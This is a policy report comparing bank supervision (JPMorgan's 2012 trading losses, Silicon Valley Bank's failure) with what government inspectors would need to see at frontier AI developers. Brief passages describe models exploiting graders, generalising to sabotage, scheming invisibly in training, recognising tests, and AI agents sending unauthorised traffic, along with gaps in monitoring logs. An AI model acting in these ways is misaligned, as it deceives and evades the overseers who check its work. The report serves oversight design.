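# What Embedded Government Inspectors Would Need to See at Frontier AI Developers

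## What standing access means and which records it covers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten of them in the United States in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Some older industries already have government inspectors on the premises. Under US law, slaughterhouses may not kill animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite all three as precedents for AI in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Trump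 administration was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

In this report, an inspector is a government official with a legal right to examine a company. An assessor is a private outsider who evaluates a company or its models, usually by agreement with the company. Standing access is a continuing right to see records or systems without having to wait for an incident or a product launch, or file a new request each time.

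### Supervision and its neighbours

Regulators with standing access usually practise what lawyers call supervision. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, divides supervision into information and discretion. Officials can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data. They can also decide what to examine and how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product. The two parts depend on each other. Officials who may ask for almost anything have to choose what to ask for, and a company has little reason to answer carefully if its answers can have no consequences. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe bank supervision as a ladder from question to warning to order, in which questions and warnings work only while the company believes an order could follow.

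In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett writes of "dedicated continuous supervision" because he finds the picture people tend to have, of a regulator with a desk in the building, somewhat misleading. Dedicated means that particular officials give one company sustained attention and come to know it well. Continuous means that they watch it all the time, not at fixed intervals. Officials can do both without a desk at the company. A known risk of dedicated supervision is that long acquaintance can make officials lenient. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has more than once raised the concern that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does not make its bank case managers rotate.

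A one-off audit differs from supervision mainly in timing. The auditor compares a company's practice with a standard as of a particular date, writes a report and leaves. That works reasonably well when what is being audited doesn't change. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that models used inside a developer may keep changing, because staff can continue to train them on company data and connect them to other systems without the launch dates and stable versions that customers require of a public product.

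A pre-release model test is narrower than standing access. The assessor typically reaches a model through an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers, and learns what the model can do under test conditions. Most outside evaluations of frontier models have taken this form, according to Charnock and colleagues. The test does not cover which internal systems the company's staff have let the model access, or whether anyone reviews its work.

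A criminal investigation may go deeper than either, but it ordinarily begins when somebody suspects a crime, and its purpose is to gather proof for a court. Wills describes supervisors' access as "outside the normal investigatory process". A supervisor can routinely ask to see a safety test without accusing anyone.

### Making a frontier model, and what each stage leaves behind

Work starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across close to the whole internet. The network is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the company saves checkpoints, copies of the model at one point in its training, for its own use. Training runs routinely fail partway, Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and engineers restart them from an earlier checkpoint. Pretraining leaves a series of past versions of the model, together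 with the run's settings, its data and a log of what went wrong. These records would already exist when an inspector asked for them, at least for as long as the company keeps them.

A pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. The model learns partly by imitating good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score can come from human preferences or from a reinforcement learning environment, which is a set of tasks with an automatic grader, such as programming problems with tests. The standard view was once that pretraining took about 99 per cent of the computing budget, but by mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan write, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent.

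Graders have flaws, and a model that can score well by exploiting one will learn to do so. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which this habit generalised into worse behaviour, including sabotage. They also cite work by the safety lab Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another aim. Scheming can increase during training and then stop being visible, so tests of the finished model miss it. The relevant records are the environments and their graders, results from successive checkpoints, and transcripts of the model's attempts. The transcripts often include the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

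The company also runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. These produce scores, transcripts and notes on method. The notes matter a lot because a low score on a test of a dangerous skill may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers did not try very hard to draw it out.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own research and operations. Developers use some models this way before releasing them, and never release others. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or launch training runs. By the time Kwon and Casper wrote, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reported that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. The records of internal deployment are permission settings, alerts from monitoring software, and logs of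 what AI agents did (agents are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks).

If a company releases a model, it will by then have risk assessments, sign-offs and perhaps board minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They also want records of the earlier ones, such as which training environments staff filtered, which evaluations they ran and which incidents they classed as minor.

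### Five classes of record

| Class | Typical contents | What an inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Checkpoints, settings, data, reinforcement learning environments, transcripts | Whether a worrying tendency appeared, and when |
| Evaluation results | Scores, full transcripts, notes on method | Whether the tests support the company's claims |
| Incident and near-miss records | Alerts, logs, staff reports, later analyses | Which safeguards fail in practice |
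| Internally deployed models | Models in use, permissions, activity logs, monitoring coverage | What the company's AI systems can reach, and who is watching |
| Board and decision papers | Risk assessments, minutes, objections, management information | What decision-makers knew when they decided |

An incident is an event in which an AI system or a safeguard fails and harm or unauthorised action follows. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but caused none, or only trivial harm. Someone at the company decides how to classify each event, often in a hurry, so the record should include the reasons for the classification as well as the event. Management information consists of the regular internal reports that a company's managers and board use to track performance and risk. Companies produce these reports whether or not there is a regulator, so sharing them takes little extra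 work, but staff write them for managers and select the contents based on what managers need to see.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the material differently, into structural information such as organisation charts, procedural information such as control designs, operational information such as incident records and staff interviews, and technical information such as logs and code. These categories cut across the five classes. Records about a single internally deployed model could fall into all four, and the organisation chart may be the quickest way to find out who can switch the model off.

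### Systems, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues set out three channels for reaching this material in embedded assessments, which are evaluations by outsiders who work inside the developer with access like an employee's. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to allow such assessments. The same channels would work equally well for a government inspector.

Access to systems lets an outsider test a safeguard as it runs, but the test may set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Staff can explain what nobody wrote down and where they see gaps, but they may censor themselves or move awkward conversations out of the outsider's view. Documents let the outsider check the company's claims, but companies hesitate to share them because a court may later compel disclosure. These kinds of access are most useful when each is used to check the others. For example, a report may give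 the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches. An engineer may then mention a kind of activity that never passes through the monitor, and a test on the live system can show whether the engineer is right.

Inspectors would receive some material on a schedule and some on demand. Wills expects supervision of AI to begin with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results, followed by requests for more where something raises concern. With scheduled reports, everyone knows what is due, and officials can compare one quarter with the last or one company with another. But the form can cover only what its designers thought to include, and a predictable date gives the company time to tidy up.

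A right to demand records has a different weakness, because the inspector must know enough to ask. Kwon and Casper describe a circle in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. For example, nobody can request the activity log of a model they have never heard of. Modest routine disclosure might break the circle. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Even a short account of that kind would give an inspector somewhere to start. A login to the company's live systems blurs the distinction between records provided on demand and records disclosed routinely, since its holder can look without asking anyone.

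### The general case for and against

The case for standing access starts from the fact that developers know much more about their models than the state does. Once a model is released, outsiders can learn about it from user complaints, independent research and press reports. Kwon and Casper observe that a model used only inside the company produces no such evidence, so officials learn what the company chooses to tell them. Models can also be dangerous before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if models acquire dangerous properties, they will probably do so during training, when those properties are also hardest to identify. An internally deployed model with wide permissions could damage the systems around it, or the next model, even if no customer ever used it. Wills adds that many of the gravest risks remain speculative, and that a government able to watch developers closely can hold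 off on rigid rules until it has evidence. That should appeal to people who dislike regulation, but it works only if inspectors can recognise the evidence when they see it.

Much of the case against standing access comes from banking. Continuous supervision is expensive and may favour large firms that can absorb the cost, as the bank-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill argued in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese relay of a CNBC report. It also puts secrets at risk, because officials who hold a company's files become a target for hackers. US bank regulators said in July 2026 that they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive supervisory information, with on-site review as one alternative, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026). Supervision also lets the state intrude on private business, through officials who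 may use their discretion arbitrarily. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defends it only where no other form of regulation can do the job. The state is currently pulling back in banking, where the head of the OCC is limiting the days examiners may spend at banks, according to *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026). Access can also give false assurance. Three of the four largest bank failures in US history, by nominal assets, came in the spring of 2023 (Tarullo, 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*), and all three banks had supervisors.

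### Four questions to put to a record

Better security and bigger budgets can ease the worries about secrecy and cost. False assurance is harder to address, because giving inspectors more records may only make it worse. Whether a record would help an inspector depends on whether it is complete, whether it would reach the inspector without being requested, whether the inspector can recognize the risk in it, and whether it arrives in time to act.

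Monitoring can have gaps for innocent reasons. Running the best monitor on everything is expensive, so developers often apply cheap monitors broadly and reserve strong ones for the activity they think riskiest. An inspector who saw only the alerts might mistake a lack of alerts about poorly monitored activity for good behaviour. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that records reach outsiders, either. Many events that should trigger a report are visible only inside the developer, as Charnock and colleagues note, so outsiders depend on company staff to notice them and judge that they must be reported.

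Risk was easier to assess in traditional banking. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes a bank's scorecard as usually a short list of weighted factors, which supervisors could trace to documents inside the bank and which stayed the same for a while. An inspector cannot spot a tendency to deceive by looking through a checkpoint's weights, so they have to test the model or rely on someone else's test. Good behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret if the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

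On timing, Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example from OpenAI, where engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Since even insiders took about two months to understand the warning signs, an inspector with instant access to the same logs might have understood them no sooner.

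## What bank examiners receive: JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives that a small group in its London office traded. About 65 OCC examiners were working at the bank at the time, with a legal right to see nearly anything they asked for. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on the bank's emails, recorded calls and interviews with the examiners. It gives an unusually clear account of which documents the examiners had and what they did with them.

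### What the law entitles examiners to see

The OCC's examination power goes back to the National Bank Act of 1864. The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* now allows an examiner to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers and agents under oath. The section doesn't list which records examiners may see, so it is hard for a bank to argue that a particular spreadsheet is excluded. Until 1980 the law required examinations twice a year. Since then this section has left the frequency to the Comptroller, the head of the OCC, although another statute sets a minimum.

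The power extends to a bank's affiliates, as far as needed to understand how they affect the bank. Otherwise, a bank could avoid scrutiny by moving its riskiest business into a sister company. If an affiliate refuses, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, a trivial sum for a large bank, and can also forfeit its rights and franchises, which would put it out of business. As an intermediate sanction, the Comptroller may publish a bank's examination report, after giving 90 days' notice, if the bank doesn't act on the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days. A separate law, the Bank Service Company Act, lets regulators examine outside firms that perform certain services for banks, such as data processing.

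Section 1828(x) of the same title of the U.S. Code also lets a bank give its regulator a legally privileged document and still withhold it from everyone else. An AI developer that gives a private assessor a memo from its lawyers ordinarily has no such protection, which makes developers reluctant to share documents.

The OCC keeps examiners at the largest banks full-time, though the statute doesn't require it to. An older OCC handbook says the reason is the vast scale of those banks' operations. The current manual is the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2022), which examiners use alongside other handbooks, including one on information technology. When the OCC (2019) updated an earlier set of handbooks, it included material on its authority to see banks' books and records, perhaps because even a very broad statute leaves room for arguments about particular requests.

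### The papers that arrive

Every US bank files a call report each quarter, with its balance sheet, its income and detailed schedules of loans, securities and derivatives. All banks use the same forms and accounting definitions, so examiners can compare one bank with another or with its own past. But the report shows a bank's positions only on the last day of the quarter and arrives weeks later, so examiners relying on it could miss a trading position that doubled and collapsed between reports.

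Examiners depend on management information for anything faster. A large bank's trading units calculate their profit or loss and several measures of risk every day. Each unit has limits on those measures, and when a unit exceeds one, the risk department sends a breach notice to the managers responsible. Senior managers receive monthly packs that combine the figures with commentary. Examiners typically receive many of these reports routinely and can ask for the rest.

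Reports become less detailed as they move up the organisation. A trader sees individual contracts, the head of the unit sees totals for each portfolio, and the board may see a single number for the whole bank. At every step, gains in one portfolio offset losses in another. The people at the top need these summaries because they cannot run a bank from a list of its trades, but an examiner who receives only the top-level report may never learn that a particular portfolio exists.

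Other papers deal with whether the figures can be trusted. Internal auditors report on weak controls and track whether managers fix them. Board and committee papers record the choices put to directors and sometimes the directors' objections. Model validation files contain tests of the mathematical models the bank uses to price contracts and measure risk. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance asking banks to keep an inventory of these models and to have each model checked by people independent of its developers. Examiners also interview staff, from traders to the chief executive, and can ask several people the same question.

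### A portfolio that examiners barely knew about

The losses came from JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. In 2006 the office began trading credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely investors think certain borrowers are to default. The bank called these trades the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and described them as a hedge against losses elsewhere in the bank.

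During 2011 the portfolio's net notional size, meaning the face value of its contracts after offsetting positions cancel out, rose from $4 billion to $51 billion. In December management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to work out how much capital a bank needs. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought new ones that were supposed to offset them. By the end of March 2012 the net notional size was $157 billion. One of the traders, Bruno Iksil, held such large positions that others in the market nicknamed him the London Whale.

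The portfolio lost money in January, February and March. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March, and the first press stories appeared on 6 April. On 10 May the bank announced losses of about $2 billion, and the losses kept growing for the rest of the year.

The Subcommittee found that no bank document given to the OCC mentioned the portfolio by name until January 2012, about six years after the trading began. That month the Chief Investment Office told examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio. The bank did not alert them that the portfolio had grown roughly tenfold in 2011, or that it then tripled. Its routine reports had no figures specific to the portfolio, so the examiners saw only results for the whole office, where losses of a few hundred million dollars could easily go unnoticed. For a time in early 2012, the examiners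 also did not receive the office's monthly valuation reports, which would have helped. They did not ask for them until April, after the press stories.

The examiners had met resistance before. JPMorgan once stopped sending the OCC daily profit-and-loss figures for its investment bank, a separate division, citing a fear of leaks. The examiners had to argue to get them back. After an examination in 2010, the OCC told the Chief Investment Office to document its investment policies and decisions better. Drew objected that senior managers already understood what the office was doing and that it had little need for more limits, controls or reports. The OCC didn't later check whether the office had complied. With a list of reports due and recommendations outstanding, examiners would have noticed the missing valuation reports and the unfinished work from 2010, even if they knew nothing about derivatives.

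### More than 330 breaches

The Chief Investment Office had five kinds of limit or warning level, including limits on value at risk, on losses in hypothetical market crises and on sensitivity to credit spreads (the extra interest that investors demand for lending to risky borrowers). The portfolio's trades breached all five in the first quarter of 2012. The Subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches from January through April, about 170 in the first quarter and about 160 in April.

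The number of breaches overstates how useful the warning was. The first 170 or so came while the bank could still have kept the portfolio from growing. By April the traders had stopped trading, and April's breaches mostly reflected a position too large to sell quickly. Some breaches were large. The office had a $5 million limit on CS01, the amount it would gain or lose if credit spreads moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. Its CS01 was about twice the limit in January and more than ten times the limit by mid-April.

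Managers received the notices and mostly either ignored them or raised the limit. The OCC also received risk reports that showed breaches, and didn't investigate. Repeated breaches are easy to get used to, particularly when managers have an explanation for each one, such as that the measure is out of date or a better one is coming. Sometimes the explanation is right, but an examiner can ask for a list of the trades behind the measure without first deciding whether the measure is good.

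Another measure, the comprehensive risk measure, pointed to a much larger potential loss. Banks had to calculate it for capital purposes, and it estimates a loss so severe that the portfolio should exceed it in only one year out of a thousand. In early 2012 it came to $6.3 billion for the Chief Investment Office's credit trades. A senior risk manager there dismissed the result as "garbage". The eventual loss was close to that figure, though this may be partly luck, since the measure wasn't designed to forecast the loss in a particular year. An examiner would still have had reason to ask why this measure implied a catastrophe was possible when value at risk had just fallen by half.

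### How the value-at-risk figure halved

Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, with a stated probability that the loss will be larger. JPMorgan's figures used one day and 5 per cent. If L is the next day's loss, VaR is the amount v that satisfies

P(L > v) = 0.05

A VaR of $132 million means that the portfolio should lose more than $132 million on about one trading day in twenty. It does not measure how much more.

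In the simplest version, daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, and VaR is 1.645 times the curve's standard deviation. A standard deviation of about $80 million gives a VaR of $132 million. Switching to a method that estimates the standard deviation at $40 million lowers VaR to $66 million without any change in positions.

For four days in January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank's value at risk (VaR) over its $125 million limit, which Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, then agreed to raise temporarily to $140 million. On 27 January, the office's own VaR was $132 million, well above its $95 million limit. The office switched to a new VaR model at the end of the month, and on 30 January its VaR was $66 million.

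The new model put the office's VaR at $66 million, which brought it back under the $95 million limit. The office could then enlarge every position by 44 per cent before it reached the limit again. The old model would have put the VaR of that larger portfolio at $190 million, so the bank had in effect doubled the limit without anyone having to sign off on the increase.

| | Old model | New model |
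|---|---|---|
| VaR at the changeover | $132 million | $66 million |
| Position relative to the $95 million limit | $37 million over | $29 million under |
| VaR if every position grew by 44 per cent | $190 million | $95 million |
| Average VaR for the first quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

JPMorgan published the quarterly averages in the last row. In April it reported $67 million without mentioning that the model had changed, and on 10 May, after going back to the old model, it replaced that figure with $129 million. The portfolio's net notional size had meanwhile tripled. VaR needn't rise in step with notional size, because positions can offset each other, but anyone who had only the April figure would have had no reason to suspect that the portfolio had become riskier.

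A bank can have good reasons to replace a model, and the people who built the new one thought the old one exaggerated the risk. But the new model had serious defects. Staff ran it in a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) describes one mistake. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet was meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, dividing the change by the average (102) gives 3.9 per cent, while dividing it by the sum (204) gives 2 per cent. The mistake halves every movement, so the market looks half as volatile as it is. The mistake probably wasn't the only reason VaR fell, since the bank had expected the new model to produce a lower figure anyway.

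The OCC knew about the change because the bank had sent it notices in January that mentioned the breaches and forecast that a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44 per cent. The examiners didn't ask for the model or question the size of the drop. A summary figure can fall because the risk fell or because the method changed, so an examiner needs the method and its change history along with the figure. The history should include who asked for each change and why, who approved it, and what problems remained open at the time. It should also include a parallel run, in which staff apply the old and new versions to the same positions on the same day. A parallel run alone would have shown that the new model could account for the whole drop on 30 January.

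Backtesting, which compares a model's estimates with what happened afterwards, is a slower check. Under a sound model with a 5 per cent threshold, losses should exceed VaR on about one trading day a month. If the model underestimates the standard deviation by half, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, they should exceed it on about four. An examiner watching for this could have grown suspicious within a month or two, but the portfolio was growing so fast that this was most of the time available. The Subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk when the bank adopts it.

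### Prices the traders chose themselves

The portfolio's VaR, an estimate of future losses, was too low, and so were its reported losses to date. Credit derivatives of this kind don't have one official price. Dealers quote a range, and the Chief Investment Office had normally valued its positions near the middle. If dealers would buy a contract at 100 and sell it at 102, the office would record 101. From January the traders increasingly picked values from the favourable end of the range. One trader's spreadsheet showed that this practice had hidden $432 million of losses by 16 March. In July the bank restated its first-quarter results and added $660 million in losses.

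Each side of a derivatives contract values it regularly, and the side that is losing hands over collateral. The firms on the other side of JPMorgan's trades disputed its valuations, and at their height the disputes involved $690 million. JPMorgan's investment bank also valued some of the same instruments differently from the Chief Investment Office. An examiner with the log of collateral disputes, or with both divisions' prices for one contract, could have found the problem without knowing anything about the traders' motives. JPMorgan's internal auditors criticised controls at the Chief Investment Office's London credit operation, but their report is dated 30 March, a week after Drew stopped the trading.

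When the press stories appeared in April, the examiners asked the bank about the trades. The bank gave them reassurances and aggregate figures, and later that month OCC staff treated the matter as closed. Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, told investors on 13 April that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". In early May the bank told the OCC that the portfolio had lost about $1.6 billion.

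The Subcommittee criticised JPMorgan for withholding a lot of information. But by the end of January the examiners knew the portfolio's name and had notice of the limit breaches and of a new model that would nearly halve the main measure of risk. Any of these would have justified using their power to demand the list of positions. The 65 examiners had an enormous bank to cover, and the Chief Investment Office, which was supposed to invest conservatively, may have seemed one of its duller parts.

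A team of international regulators later reviewed the OCC's methods at the request of the Comptroller, Tom Curry. It recommended moving resident examiners out of the largest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. That might help prevent officials from growing too close to a bank, but it seems unlikely that working from a different office would have led anyone to ask for the VaR model. Silicon Valley Bank and studies of inspection provide better evidence than this case on whether on-site examiners find things that routine reports miss.

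### What the same records would be at an AI developer

Most of the bank records in this case have some counterpart at a frontier developer, but several of the matches are loose.

| Bank record | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly call report | A regular report to government on models, safeguards and test results | Developers have no shared definitions like those of accounting |
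| Daily profit and risk reports | Monitoring summaries for internally deployed models and for training runs | No common unit such as dollars, so results don't add up to a total |
| Limit-breach notices | Notices that a model has reached a danger threshold in the company's safety policy | Tests are occasional, and many thresholds are verbal descriptions |
| Internal audit findings | The same, where the developer has an audit function | The auditors may lack the skills to test a model |
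| Board and committee papers | Papers behind release decisions | Many important decisions come long before a release |
| Model validation files | Notes on evaluation methods, and tests of graders and monitoring software | The model under test may recognise the test |
| List of trading positions | List of models in use, with their permissions | A model's permissions don't show what it will do with them |
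| Trade records | Activity logs and transcripts of AI agents | The volume is enormous, and some activity may go unlogged |
| Counterparties' valuations and collateral disputes | None for a model used only inside the company | No outsider has a matching record |
| Double-entry accounts | None | See below |
| Staff interviews | The same | The weakness is the same too: staff may hold back |

Evaluation results can have nearly the same problem as the VaR figures. Suppose a developer reports that the share of test transcripts with deceptive behaviour has fallen from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. The new model may be more honest, or somebody may have rewritten the instructions for the software that grades the transcripts. To find out, an inspector could have the developer run the old and new graders on the same thousand transcripts. If the old one flags 40 and the new one flags 20, the change of grader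 could explain the entire drop. The developer can run this test only if it has kept the old grader and the transcripts, so an inspector would need to make sure in advance that it keeps them.

Double-entry accounts are harder to replace. A bank records every transaction in at least two places. When it lends $1 million by crediting a customer's account, it records a $1 million loan as an asset and a $1 million deposit as a liability. The two sides of the books must balance, and if they don't, an examiner can tell that something is wrong before knowing what it is. Balanced books can still contain bad valuations, as JPMorgan's did, but the collateral disputes offered a second check from outside the bank. An AI developer's log of its agents' actions has neither check. If a monitoring system misses an action, the log omits it, and there is no matching record to reveal the gap.

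Computing power is probably the nearest thing to an exception, because a developer's supply of it is finite and somebody pays for it. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer's list of training runs and other jobs accounts for 6.5 million, and idle time and repairs for 0.4 million, then 0.3 million are missing, and an inspector can ask what ran during those hours. The inspector could also check the developer's figures against the cloud provider's invoices or the data centre's electricity records, which the developer doesn't control. This reconciliation could uncover a training run or a model missing from the list, but it wouldn't show how the listed models behaved.

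## What on-site examination adds to routine reports: Silicon Valley Bank and the inspection studies

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $212 billion in assets when California's bank regulator closed it on 10 March 2023. Its customers were mainly technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. SVB's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had known for more than a year about several of the weaknesses that caused the bank to fail, whereas JPMorgan's examiners barely knew about the portfolio that lost money in 2012.

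In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own role, usually called the Barr report after Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, who had asked for it. Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote it in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that they had the benefit of hindsight and that longer work might lead to different conclusions.

### How SVB failed

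SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as its customers raised money from investors and deposited it. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about 80 per cent of its face value once new bonds pay 4 per cent. A bank still gets all its money back if it holds the bond to maturity, but it can hold the bond that long only if its depositors stay.

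Most of SVB's deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85 per cent of its deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review.

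### Interest-rate risk: a warning from 2020

Banks measure interest-rate risk in two main ways. One is to forecast net interest income, which is what the bank earns on its assets minus what it pays on deposits and other borrowing, usually over the next year. The other is to calculate the economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of all the bank's assets minus the present value of all its liabilities, and see how far it would fall if rates rose. A rough formula for the change is

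change in EVE ≈ −(D_A × A − D_L × L) × Δr

where A and L are the values of assets and liabilities, Δr is the change in interest rates, and D_A and D_L are durations, which measure in years how sensitive each side is to interest rates. Money tied up for longer has a longer duration.

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets with a duration of four years and $184 billion of deposits with a duration of two. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, its economic value of equity (EVE) falls by about $4.3 billion, or 27 per cent of the bank's $16 billion of equity. But most deposits have no fixed term, so the bank has to assume how long customers will leave their money. If it assumes a duration of three years instead of two, the estimated loss drops to about $2.5 billion, even though its assets and deposits are the same.

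SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022. It had been breaching its own EVE limits on and off since 2017, and the new assumption temporarily brought EVE back within those limits. The reviewers considered the change poorly supported. Management was paying more attention to net interest income, which its models predicted would rise with interest rates. From March 2022, it removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates.

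Supervisors could see the EVE breaches in their annual examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022. They responded with written advisories and verbal remarks, which carry less weight than a formal finding that the bank must fix something. In January 2022 the bank told them it was considering lengthening its deposit assumption, and in April it showed them a list of gaps in its management of interest-rate risk. The supervisors recorded no concerns on either occasion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review (SVBFG was SVB's parent company). They considered a dedicated examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first. They issued their first formal finding on interest-rate risk in November 2022, after the bank told them its income was about to fall, although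 its model had predicted a rise.

Staffing probably explains some of this. In the annual examinations, a single examiner spent two or three weeks covering interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, and sometimes also liquidity and the bank's models.

### Liquidity: what a full examination found

Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. SVB had the top liquidity rating from 2017 to 2021, partly because routine reports made it look safe. One common measure, the ratio of "core" deposits to total assets, leaves out certain kinds of deposit that tend to move quickly, but it counted SVB's large uninsured accounts as stable.

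When SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, it moved to a Federal Reserve team that supervises larger banks. That August the new team, with specialists from elsewhere in the Federal Reserve System, began a full examination of how SVB managed liquidity, and on 2 November it issued six formal findings. The bank had received its last top rating only in May. The new team was preparing SVB for stricter rules, which might explain part of the difference, but the reviewers note that the bank also fell short of guidance for banks of every size. So examiners had probably missed long-standing weaknesses in the earlier, lighter reviews.

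Because of the findings, SVB redesigned its liquidity stress test, an estimate of how much cash it would need in a crisis and how much it could raise. The new test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days, as of the end of August 2022, and about $23 billion over 90 days, as of the end of September. Management and supervisors called the 30-day gap "operational" because the bank owned enough securities but had not arranged to borrow against them quickly. In October SVB changed two of the test's assumptions, which lowered the estimate of the cash it would need over 30 days by about $13 billion. The supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in a 2023 review.

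JPMorgan had likewise brought its value at risk back under a limit by changing the model. SVB's supervisors had another warning, because the test assumed that a large share of withdrawals would come only after the first 30 days. A sensitivity test showed that up to $27 billion more might leave within those 30 days. SVB's customers later withdrew over $40 billion in one day.

### Sixteen months without an enforcement action

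SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve calls these findings "matters requiring attention" or, if more urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". The table shows how the response developed.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | SVB was breaching its EVE limits | Gave advisories and verbal remarks |
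| November 2021 | Liquidity management had basic weaknesses | Issued six findings, but delayed a downgrade |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | The new stress test showed a shortfall | Downgraded SVB, then planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | The income model was unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
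| March 2023 | Depositors were leaving | Had not finished the agreement or the second downgrade |

Supervisors considered lowering Silicon Valley Bank's governance rating in autumn 2021. But a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and the supervisors thought they needed more evidence to reverse that rating. Federal Reserve Board staff gave them six more months. The August 2022 downgrade was the first since at least 2017, and supervisors still rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory.

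The downgrade led supervisors to start drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to correct problems. Drafts had to pass through the San Francisco Reserve Bank, two groups of staff at the Board in Washington and the California regulator. The Federal Reserve reviewers found that supervisors also delayed the memorandum while they considered whether upcoming examinations might add to it. The memorandum was still a draft after more than seven months.

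Meanwhile the warnings were becoming more specific. On 1 December 2022 the supervisory team told senior officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that SVB could take large losses if it had to sell securities. A briefing for the Board on 14 February 2023, less than four weeks before the bank failed, named SVB as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

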